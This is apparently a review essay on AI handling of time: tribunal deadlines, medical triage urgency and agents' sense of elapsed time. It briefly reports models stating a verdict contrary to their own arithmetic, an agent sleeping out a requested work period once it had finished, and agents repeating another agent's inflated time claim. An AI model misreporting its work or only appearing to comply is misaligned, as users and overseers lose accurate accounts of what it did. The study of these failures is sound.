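*Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) compares two ways of finding UK tribunal deadlines. In the direct method, a model reads a judgment and the relevant statute, then gives the deadline, its working and a verdict of "in time" or "late". In the other method, a model only extracts the dated facts. A program then matches one of those facts to the event from which the statute counts the deadline, and does the calculation. If the program finds no suitable fact, or several that conflict, it gives no deadline and reports why.

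Zhyrko and colleagues used six Employment Appeal Tribunal judgments from 2025 and 2026. One raised time limits under two statutes, so there were seven test cases. For the direct method, they deleted every sentence that stated the deadline or whether the claim was late.

The engine first received dates that people had checked. It matched six of the seven verdicts and every date that a judge had stated. It missed the seventh because that judgment leaves out the conciliation dates. The matching dates are more convincing than the six verdicts, which are weak evidence on their own because only one of the real claims was in time, so a program that called every claim late would have scored about as well.

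GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the four models that answered directly. It subtracted the extra day every time, but it got only three of six deadlines exactly right and three of seven verdicts right. In two of the wrong answers, it worked out that the claim was late but then concluded that it was in time. Two smaller models from the same family made this mistake four times between them. None of the three models called a claim late after working out that it was in time.

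The answer form put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the models may have chosen a verdict before calculating. Zhyrko and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their data whether this happened or whether the models calculated first and then misreported the result. Asking for the verdict last would be an easy way to find out.

They call judging a late claim as timely "the costly error". That is right for a user who is still deciding when to file, because they may wait if the agent gives a deadline that is too late. For a user who is ready to file today, the opposite error may do more harm. The user may abandon a good claim if the agent wrongly says that time has run out, whereas if it wrongly says that there is still time, the user files and the tribunal decides.

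Seven cases are too few to measure how often either method fails, so Zhyrko and colleagues made more. In each case, they moved the anchor event and everything before it one day at a time across 61 days around the legal boundary, and kept the dates of conciliation and filing fixed. This gave 427 versions, about half of them filed in time. They ran this test on two small models but not on GPT-5.4.

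With Google's gemma4:e4b extracting the facts, the engine answered 286 of the 427 versions and got 90.2% of those answers right. Gemma got 61.2% of the same 286 right when asked directly. The engine gave no answer to the other 141. If those count as errors, its score drops to 60.4%, slightly below the 64.6% gemma scored when it answered all 427 directly.

The versions that the engine left unanswered were not the ones gemma most often got wrong. Gemma's direct answers were right in 71.6% of them. A system that used the engine's answer where there was one and gemma's direct answer everywhere else would have been right in 359 of the 427, or 84%. It would also have given about 40 wrong verdicts where the engine had correctly given no answer.

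The direct answers were also inconsistent. As the dismissal date moves later, the verdict should change once in each series of 61, from late to in time, for a total of seven changes. Gemma's direct verdicts changed 68 times, so moving the dismissal by a single day often reversed the answer for no legal reason. With the engine, the verdict changed 24 times.

These percentages are less precise than results from 427 independent questions would be, because the effective sample is only seven cases. The 61 versions of each case share nearly the same text, and a system that misreads one will usually misread the others. When scores are averaged by case, the engine leads 87% to 66%. The same engine also produced the answer key, so the test could not reveal a misreading of the law built into the engine.

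A model's answers about a deadline can agree with each other and still be wrong, so checking them for consistency can't safely replace checking the dates. Zhyrko and colleagues separately asked GPT-5.4 six questions about each case, such as when the period ended and how many days late the claim was. Its answers contradicted each other in four of the seven cases. When the researchers put all six questions in one prompt, the contradictions disappeared, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four.

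### Why the anchor event is the hard part

A short program can calculate the deadline without error once it has the anchor date, the period and the pauses. Choosing the anchor date means deciding which event starts the period under the law. The statute on unfair dismissal counts from the "effective date of termination", but a judgment may describe a meeting, a letter, a last day at work and a final payment without calling any of them that. The engine often gave no answer because it could not match the statute's phrase to a fact that the model had labelled "dismissal".

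A wrong starting date cannot be detected from the calculation alone. Suppose that a model misreads the letter of 14 March 2025 as giving four weeks' notice. It would count from 11 April, reach 10 July, and add the 28 days of conciliation to get 7 August. That date is eight days too late, although every step after the misreading is correct.

The results on the shifted cases fit this explanation. When gemma found the right anchor date, the engine's verdict was correct 98.3% of the time. In the 52 versions answered from a wrong anchor date, the verdict was correct 54% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Those versions account for 24 of the 28 errors.

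The system can also reach a correct verdict from the wrong dates. In one run on an original judgment, it counted from the end of a period of harassment, although the series of acts in the claim ended later, and it mistook an internal grievance for the tribunal claim. Both dates were wrong by more than 200 days, but the engine still correctly found that the claim was late.

Language models made similar errors with contracts. Zhyrko and colleagues had a model extract time periods, and the events that started them, from 41 contracts. It found ten that the engine could calculate, but only three were right. In one case, it found the right period, 21 days, but counted it from the date of a letter instead of the date the agreement took effect. A legal professional who tried the released tool on immigration documents found that it had counted one deadline from the date of a decision, although the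 statute counts from the date the person was notified.

The anchor sometimes depends on a legal judgement that careful reading cannot settle, such as which incident in a discrimination claim was the last in the series. In one such case, all four models chose an end date 206 days away from the tribunal's. The appeal court said that the tribunal's view was clearly open to it, so the models' view may also have been reasonable. A dispute may also include a date that the tribunal rejected. In one run, the extracting model took the claimant's rejected date as the date of dismissal.

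Lawyers also get such deadlines wrong. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *C Raison v DF Capital Bank Ltd & Ors* (2025), an executive had notified Acas four days before her job ended. She filed her claim on 30 May 2023 after taking a solicitor's advice, which would have been in time if every day of conciliation had extended the limit. The tribunals held that only the conciliation days after her job ended counted, because the time limit had not started running before then, so the deadline was 27 May.

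Earlier tribunals had disagreed on the point. The employment judge said that, with the law in doubt, the only reasonable course for her advisers was to file by the earlier date. An agent that cannot decide which of two dates a deadline runs from could follow the same rule, since filing a few days early usually does little harm. Zhyrko and colleagues' engine supports this by listing the conflicting dates and the deadline each would produce.

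The date from which a deadline runs is probably harder to establish when an agent is talking to a user than it was in these tests. A tribunal judgment sets out the events after both sides have argued about them, but a user may say only "they let me go in September". The agent then has to ask whether there was a letter, when it arrived and whether the employer gave notice.

### Time limits that nobody asks about

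Marín, Li and colleagues, and Zhyrko and colleagues all asked about the deadline directly, so their tests cannot show whether a model would notice it unprompted. No one appears to have published a study of whether models raise the time limit themselves when asked only about the merits of a claim.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, an audit of chatbots' legal advice, in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They took 65 American court cases about people who had relied on unlicensed advisers, in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. They rewrote each case as a first-person account followed by three requests for help, and gave these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They then labelled whether each of the 26,910 responses gave advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and whether it referred the user to a lawyer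 or another outside source of legal help.

About 58% of the responses contained such advice, and newer models gave it more often and recommended a lawyer less often. Neither label records whether a response mentions a time limit, so a detailed analysis of a claim would be labelled the same with or without the deadline. The fall in referrals still matters for deadlines, because a lawyer would normally ask about dates at the first meeting. Four attorneys who read a sample of the conversations found that the chatbots often failed to ask for important facts.

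Two Chinese benchmarks address the question indirectly. *LexRubric* (2026) grades open-ended legal answers against lists of required points. In one example from its grading instructions, a user asks what to do about a court summons, and the answer must tell them to take it seriously and respond on time or see a lawyer promptly. The user doesn't mention a deadline, so this item tests whether a model warns about one unprompted. However, a summons is an obvious cue that a deadline may exist, and a question about whether an employer acted fairly has no such cue.

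*LexPilot* (2026) tests whether a model asks the right questions. A second model plays the client. It is given the facts of a real civil case and told to reveal a hidden fact only when asked about it specifically. If the hidden fact were the date of dismissal, a model that never asked for it could not work out the deadline, even if it scored well when the prompt supplied the dates.

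## Tests of urgency in medical advice

A chatbot's advice to see a doctor within 48 hours implies an estimate of how long the patient can safely wait, and so of the harm from delay, even when nobody has mentioned a deadline. A wrong estimate can be fatal. Treatment for a stroke, a heart attack or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) does less good the later it starts.

Anand Kumar and colleagues measured this decline in septic shock, in which sepsis causes a dangerous drop in blood pressure. In their 2006 study in *Critical Care Medicine*, about 80% of patients who received an effective antibiotic within an hour of the drop survived. Over the next six hours, survival was an average of 7.6% lower for each hour of delay. The study used hospital records and did not assign patients to early or late treatment, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the decline.

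Researchers usually test medical urgency with triage vignettes, which are short written cases. Clinicians first agree on how urgently each patient needs care, and the researchers compare the model's answer with that reference level. Advising less urgent care than the reference is under-triage, and advising more urgent care is over-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the reference from the answer, so a negative score means under-triage. A model cannot over-triage a case at the most urgent level or under-triage one at the least urgent level.

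### Emergencies that look mild

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which offers health guidance to the public, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, remarks from family or friends, and obstacles to getting care, and collected 960 answers.

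Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). Three physicians set the reference levels using clinical guidelines.

Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. Among these, ChatGPT Health was right in 93% of answers at level B and 77% at level C, but in only 35% at level A and 48% at level D. In 33 of the 64 answers to emergencies (level D), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

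Those 64 answers covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in 5 of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them in 128 answers.

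Its explanations suggest why. In the asthma case it noted slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". It recognised ketoacidosis but sometimes called it early or mild and recommended care outside hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how the illness will develop. In such cases the harm from delay accelerates, so a model that judges only the patient's current condition will underestimate it.

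The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because stroke and severe allergic reactions are also much better known as emergencies. ChatGPT Health's results may reflect that familiarity rather than a failure to project the illness forward. A test that included well-known emergencies with mild early symptoms could distinguish between these explanations. ChatGPT Health also ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini, at the time.

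### The same cases on newer models

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the patient in 8 of 48 answers to emergency cases (17%), and all 8 were for the asthma case without measurements.

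This result may not be better than ChatGPT Health's. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency prompts they used (25%).

They then rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them, keeping the facts the same. The models answered either in free text or with a single letter. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged which level each free-text answer belonged to. The table shows how many of 12 answers counted as "emergency department now", with both counts where the two judges disagreed.

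| Emergency | Original prompt, letter | Patient's words, free text | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

In free text, the under-triage rate rose to 50%, about the same as the original finding for ChatGPT Health. The judges put every one of these errors at level C ("within 24 to 48 hours"), but the advice was more urgent than that. In the asthma case without measurements, the models told the patient to be seen that day, within hours. The scale has no level between "now" and "in the next two days", so a judge has to choose one of those.

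The format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of its 25 answers by letter but recommended it in all 25 free-text answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that each format produced a new answer, so they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

They also question the reference level. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. Asthma accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 emergency errors, so the tool's 52% under-triage rate depends heavily on the reference level for asthma. One physician's view doesn't overturn the judgement of three who worked from guidelines, but clinicians often disagree about urgency. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage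 to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same level as physicians for only 53% of patients, while ChatGPT 4o did so for 76% and Grok 3 for 47%.

About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. This advice is sensible under the stopping rule because the check takes minutes and could change the decision. It also covers patients who have no meter. A multiple-choice test that accepts only one letter gives no credit for this kind of conditional advice.

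Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried telling models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how urgently the patient needed to be seen. A slow-growing cancer, for example, is serious, but a day's delay rarely matters. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90%, the highest accuracy in the study. Two Claude models scored lower with extended thinking than without it, mainly because they over-triaged more of the cases that gave only symptoms. These results are tentative because each configuration was run only once.

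### Remarks that shift the urgency

Some of the prompts for ChatGPT Health included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or a false alarm. Where the physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels, these remarks raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. The increase was statistically significant, but 30 of the 32 answers that shifted with a remark stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Of all 40 shifts, with and without remarks, 21 were towards less urgent care, so there was little bias in either direction. Mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work had no significant effect.

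Ramaswamy and colleagues found that remarks from friends or relatives had no significant effect in cases with a single correct level, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues found signs of an effect in a newer model. They ran all 16 variants of the two emergency cases that gave only symptoms. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its recommendations varied most when the prompt included such a remark. A friend's reassurance is weak evidence about an illness and should not outweigh symptoms that call for treatment within hours.

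Irrelevant test results can have a larger effect. In one of the ChatGPT Health cases, a patient reported suicidal thoughts. The service showed its crisis-line banner in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only symptoms, and in none when the prompt also included normal laboratory results. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less urgent. The recommended level of care did not change, so the fault was in what triggered the banner, not in the triage advice.

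### The cost of sending everyone to hospital

An agent could avoid under-triage completely by sending every patient to the emergency department, but that would take patients' time and money and delay care for others. Suppose 1,000 people describe symptoms to an agent and 20 of them need emergency care. Sending everyone would catch all 20 but add 980 unnecessary visits. If each visit takes 15 minutes of a clinician's time, the unnecessary ones would take 245 hours.

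Staff at the entrance also sort patients by urgency, so someone with an obvious stroke would still be seen quickly. The longer wait would fall mainly on patients whose urgency is harder to see, such as someone with a worsening asthma attack who can still talk. The person asking the agent bears only a small part of this delay. An agent that considers only its own user's delay will therefore send too many people to hospital.

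ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 answers, but it sent none of these patients to the emergency department and usually recommended an ordinary appointment. It over-triaged in 95% of the non-urgent answers when the prompt gave only symptoms, compared with 34% when the prompt included findings. Most people at home have no test results to give. Some of the caution is reasonable, because a patient with a sore throat and no test result might have an infection that needs treatment.

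Researchers therefore need to report both kinds of error. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy, but 25 of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a model that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini identified all five emergencies, while the British health service's NHS 111 symptom checker referred one of them for a call from a nurse. Both chatbots also overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection that NHS 111 classified correctly. With so few cases, it isn't clear whether the chatbots were better at recognising emergencies or just more cautious.

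*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives clearer evidence. Three models each gave 150 answers to questions about breathing problems, including 50 about high-risk cases.

| Model | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Over-triage, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
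| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% |

ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged less without over-triaging more. Caution alone should have increased over-triage, so the model was probably better at telling urgent cases from the rest. Answers about high-risk cases made up a third of all answers but 23 of the 41 under-triage errors, partly because the scoring leaves more room to underestimate an urgent case than a mild one.

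An agent might limit both errors by recommending emergency care only when a case looks urgent or when it is unsure. This would work only if the agent were less confident when it was more likely to be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 96% of all ratings, so a developer could not have used their reported confidence to find the dangerous errors.

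### When members of the public ask

Patients rarely describe their symptoms as neatly as a vignette does. The ChatGPT Health cases gave exact durations and the number of times an inhaler was used, and half of them included measurements. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the tool would do worse in real use because people leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask for missing details, which the original prompt forbade.

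In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios and to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the correct choice for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

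When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of answers but chose the right level of care in only 56%. People using the models chose the right level less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgently care was needed.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later, either in answer to a question or unprompted. Follow-up questions can therefore help, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect, but the other 9 participants never mentioned further symptoms.

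Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second advice could have delayed treatment by hours, even though the chatbot answered quickly.

The three models are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. But a better model alone might not be enough, since participants did not always adopt the correct suggestions they received. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the scores were higher and only weakly related to those of real people.

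Even this trial could not measure harm from delay, because nobody in it was ill or had to travel to hospital, pay for care or decide at 3am whether to wake a relative. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from emergency departments, but those patients had already come to hospital, so the conversations cannot show whether a chatbot's advice would have brought them there in time. Evidence about actual delays must come from following patients or from records such as those in a lawsuit over delayed care for a pulmonary embolism.

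### Simulated diagnosis that charges only money

In a simulated diagnosis, the model starts with a few sentences about a patient and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. This resembles the choice between acting and learning more if the simulation penalizes the model for the time each step takes.

The best-known example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, for example, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper on the system in *Science* in October. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult published cases, while physicians with textbooks and online references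 diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency department cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which a second model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. Each visit to a physician costs $300, and each test has a price from an American health system. The simulation does not charge for time. Nori and colleagues treat money as a rough proxy for several burdens, including the time to get a result, and they acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider delays in acute illness. EconoTimes lists the October study's measures as diagnostic accuracy, the evidence requested and estimated test costs.

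A medical test's price is a poor guide to how long it takes. A bacterial culture can be cheap but take days, while an expensive scan can take minutes. If a system is penalized only for the dollar cost of tests, it has no incentive to choose the faster scan when a patient is getting worse.

The benchmark also gives an agent a reason to order tests one at a time. Suppose three tests cost $200 each and take two hours each, and the second one would settle the diagnosis. Ordering them in turn costs $400 and takes four hours, while ordering all three together costs $600 and takes two. The benchmark would favour the slower approach. In septic shock, the extra two hours would reduce survival by about 15% at the rate Kumar and colleagues found, if the patient received no antibiotic in the meantime.

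The simulation counts any number of consecutive questions as one visit, so asking thirty costs the same as asking three. Physicians in the 2025 study took an average of 11.8 minutes per case, but this was their working time in a text chat, and the patients' conditions did not worsen during it.

The lack of a penalty for delay is notable because Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also helped build Protos, which did penalize each second. The Microsoft benchmark also limits the system to asking questions, ordering tests or giving a final diagnosis. The system cannot start an antibiotic while it waits for a culture, as doctors routinely do when they suspect sepsis.

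The cases from 2025 also included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. MAI-DxO's results are strong evidence that it can find the right diagnosis and avoid wasteful tests, but they don't show whether it would work faster for a patient who needs treatment within an hour than for one who can wait a month. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

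## Experiments on whether agents know how much time has passed

None of the medical tests required a model to keep track of time, as an agent must when it helps someone submit a form twenty minutes before the deadline. Researchers have tested whether agents can work for a set period, predict how long a task will take, judge afterwards how long it took, and notice that earlier information is out of date. The best agents can now keep closely to a set period if they have a clock to read. They are much worse at predicting their own running time. The models tested on noticing outdated information were older ones, and they did only slightly better than chance.

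### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko drew AgentTime's 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from scratch. Each agent did each task three times, each with a different requested duration, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes for a science question. The researchers asked the agent to work "for a full" 20 minutes, for example, and to do the task as well as it could in that time. The agents could check a clock, and a timer outside their workspace recorded how long they took.

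OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code.

| Agent | Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

For a 20-minute request, a typical error of 1.18× means finishing after about 17 or 24 minutes, while an error of 2.86× means finishing after about 7 or 57 minutes.

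Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. Its run time varied more with the requested time on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

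Fable's overruns are better evidence of a problem with tracking time than its early stops are. It had a clock, and may have stopped early because it decided the work was finished. On the hardest questions, Fable did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then counted the requested period from that check. In one run with a 75-second request, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

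To find out whether the harness caused the difference, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Fable ended 1% of its runs on time in Codex, compared with 5% of the matching runs in Claude Code. Astra's on-time rate fell from 61% in Codex to 27% in Claude Code, mainly because it ran slightly over. It still adjusted its working time to the requested time far more than Fable did in either harness, so most of the gap comes from the models. The swapped runs also went through an intermediary service, which may account for part of Astra's fall.

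An agent can also run for the requested time but stop making progress before the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished a practical task on time. In 11, it was still making progress near the end. In 24, it re-checked earlier work, and in the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the period was over. The instruction didn't tell it to return early, so sleeping was one way to comply, but a user whose option was losing value would have gained nothing by waiting. Asking the agents to work longer seldom improved the work. For each of the three agents, the score was the same at the shortest and longest requested times on nearly two-thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest on only about a quarter.

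### Predicting how long a task will take

To decide whether it has time for more research, an agent needs to estimate how long the research will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to forecast how long a task would take and compared the forecast with its running time in a separate run that had no requested duration. Sol's forecast was too high on 83% of tasks, Astra's on 66% and Fable's on 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median running time was 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. Astra kept best to a requested time but was slightly worse than Fable at predicting its own running time, with forecasts typically off by a factor of 2.9, compared with 2.6 for Fable.

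Garikaparthi had earlier tested four models on 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, which took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median estimate was too long by a factor of 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times. The paper's main finding, that models overestimate by a factor of four to seven, therefore fits only the two OpenAI models.

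Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, in which one task often took two to four times as long as the other, but did about as well as chance on 26 pairs designed to be difficult. In 11 of these, the task that looked harder finished sooner. For example, a coding task labelled "hard" took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11, which suggests that it was judging time by apparent difficulty. Judging this way will often be good enough for an agent choosing between a quick check and a long investigation, because the difference in time is usually much larger than a second.

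The AgentTime forecasts were also more informative than their errors suggest, because they rose roughly in proportion to the actual running times. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, so a harness could reduce the error by dividing them by three. Without such a correction, an agent that overestimates its running time may skip research it had time for, and one that underestimates it may still be working when the window closes.

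### Warning that a budget will run out

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite bias. The researchers recorded five models as they solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions by searching, fixed software and managed a simulated warehouse, all without a budget limit. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say that it could not finish within the budget. Budgets were in tokens or turns, except in the warehouse, where they were in money, weeks and storage space.

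In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of their predictions still rated success as possible after 60% of the budget was used. That share dropped sharply only in the last 20% of the budget, when a user has little time left to try something else.

The warnings were still useful when they came. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at judging the budget (the correlation was only about 0.35).

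In a comment on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier AgentTime post, the post's author says BAGEN reached "opposite conclusions". Both results can be true of the same model, because AgentTime measured minutes and BAGEN mostly measured tokens. Suppose an agent expects to write 2,000 tokens at 10 tokens a second, so it predicts that a task will take 200 seconds. It actually writes 4,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second and finishes in 50 seconds. Its time estimate is four times the actual time, even though its token estimate is half the actual number.

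Failed runs probably also contribute to the difference. AgentTime's agents could stop whenever they thought they had finished, even if the result was wrong. A model stuck on one of BAGEN's puzzles could keep using tokens without getting closer to a solution, so an estimate that assumed success would be too low. BAGEN asked for most estimates partway through a run, but that timing may not fully explain the low estimates, because models also tended to guess too low when asked at the start of the puzzles and search questions. Neither study asked a model to predict both tokens and minutes for the same run, which would be the most direct way to check.

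### Judging how long a task took

Without a clock, the models in Garikaparthi's experiments were bad at estimating how much time they had already used. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds. On longer work with tools, it underestimated, giving "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

Newer agents estimate elapsed time much better when the record of their work contains timestamps. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three AgentTime agents how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. With the full session available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, that factor rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those questions, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

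This comparison probably overstates the effect of the timestamps, because the researchers also removed the record of the model's reasoning, and a long stretch of reasoning is itself a sign that time has passed. In an earlier set of runs in Claude Code, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with the running time at 0.91, slightly more strongly than the agents' own estimates did (0.86).

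In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Minghan Wang and colleagues tested whether models treat the length of a text as a measure of time. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot conversations and asked which reply had taken longer to write. When told that the writing speed was the same, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added the number of tokens in each conversation and false timestamps that showed the longer reply finishing sooner, and they counted the answer that matched the timestamps as correct. Two models trained to reason at length followed the timestamps and scored 94% and 99%. The other four scored between 13% and 49% because they often went by length instead.

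An agent that estimates elapsed time from the length of the transcript will miss any period in which nobody writes. If a user leaves a conversation on Friday and returns on Monday, the transcript is only one message longer.

Agents that work together can also pass on wrong estimates. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes AI Village, a project in which several agents share tasks. After one agent stated how long something took, another agent's next estimate was within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases without that influence. In one case, an agent said it had worked for more than 80 minutes when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

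### Noticing that information is out of date

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models account for the time that passes between messages. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 kinds of situation. In each one, an assistant looks something up or takes an action such as making a booking, and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. The assistant can answer from what it already has or use a tool to check again.

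Cheng and colleagues made three versions of each conversation, with different gaps before the last question. The gaps depended on how fast the information changes. They averaged three minutes, three days and three months for an airline's baggage rules, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for train delays. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which those people clearly agreed.

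Each of the 18 models received a score that averaged two percentages: how often it checked again when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always checks scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its average is 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. Timestamps helped some of the larger models, but none got above 65%.

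Trouble subtracting times explains little of this. When Cheng and colleagues stated the gap outright, for example "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and a few improved by 1% to 4%. Most models checked more often when given timestamps, but did so whether or not people thought a check was necessary. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts. Models also checked more often in conversations with more turns, even when the time gaps were similar. They may have used the number of turns to estimate how old the information was.

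Adding a general reminder to "be aware of the time elapsed" made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the other models. Further training greatly improved the five small models that Cheng and colleagues tried it on, so the weakness is not a fixed limit of language models. Because o3 and Qwen3 date from 2025, newer models may also do better without special training.

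People's preferences are a reasonable standard here, but they are not the same as the cost of delay. TicToc scores quick and slow checks in the same way, even though checking a train time again takes a second and could save an hour, while a slow check could use up the last minutes before a booking closes.

### Working faster when time is short

Wang and colleagues tested whether models adapt to a user's hurry by asking their six models 2,017 questions, once normally and once with a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." Answers to the urgent versions were 5.5% to 10.6% shorter on average, depending on the set of questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier sets and rose slightly on the hardest.

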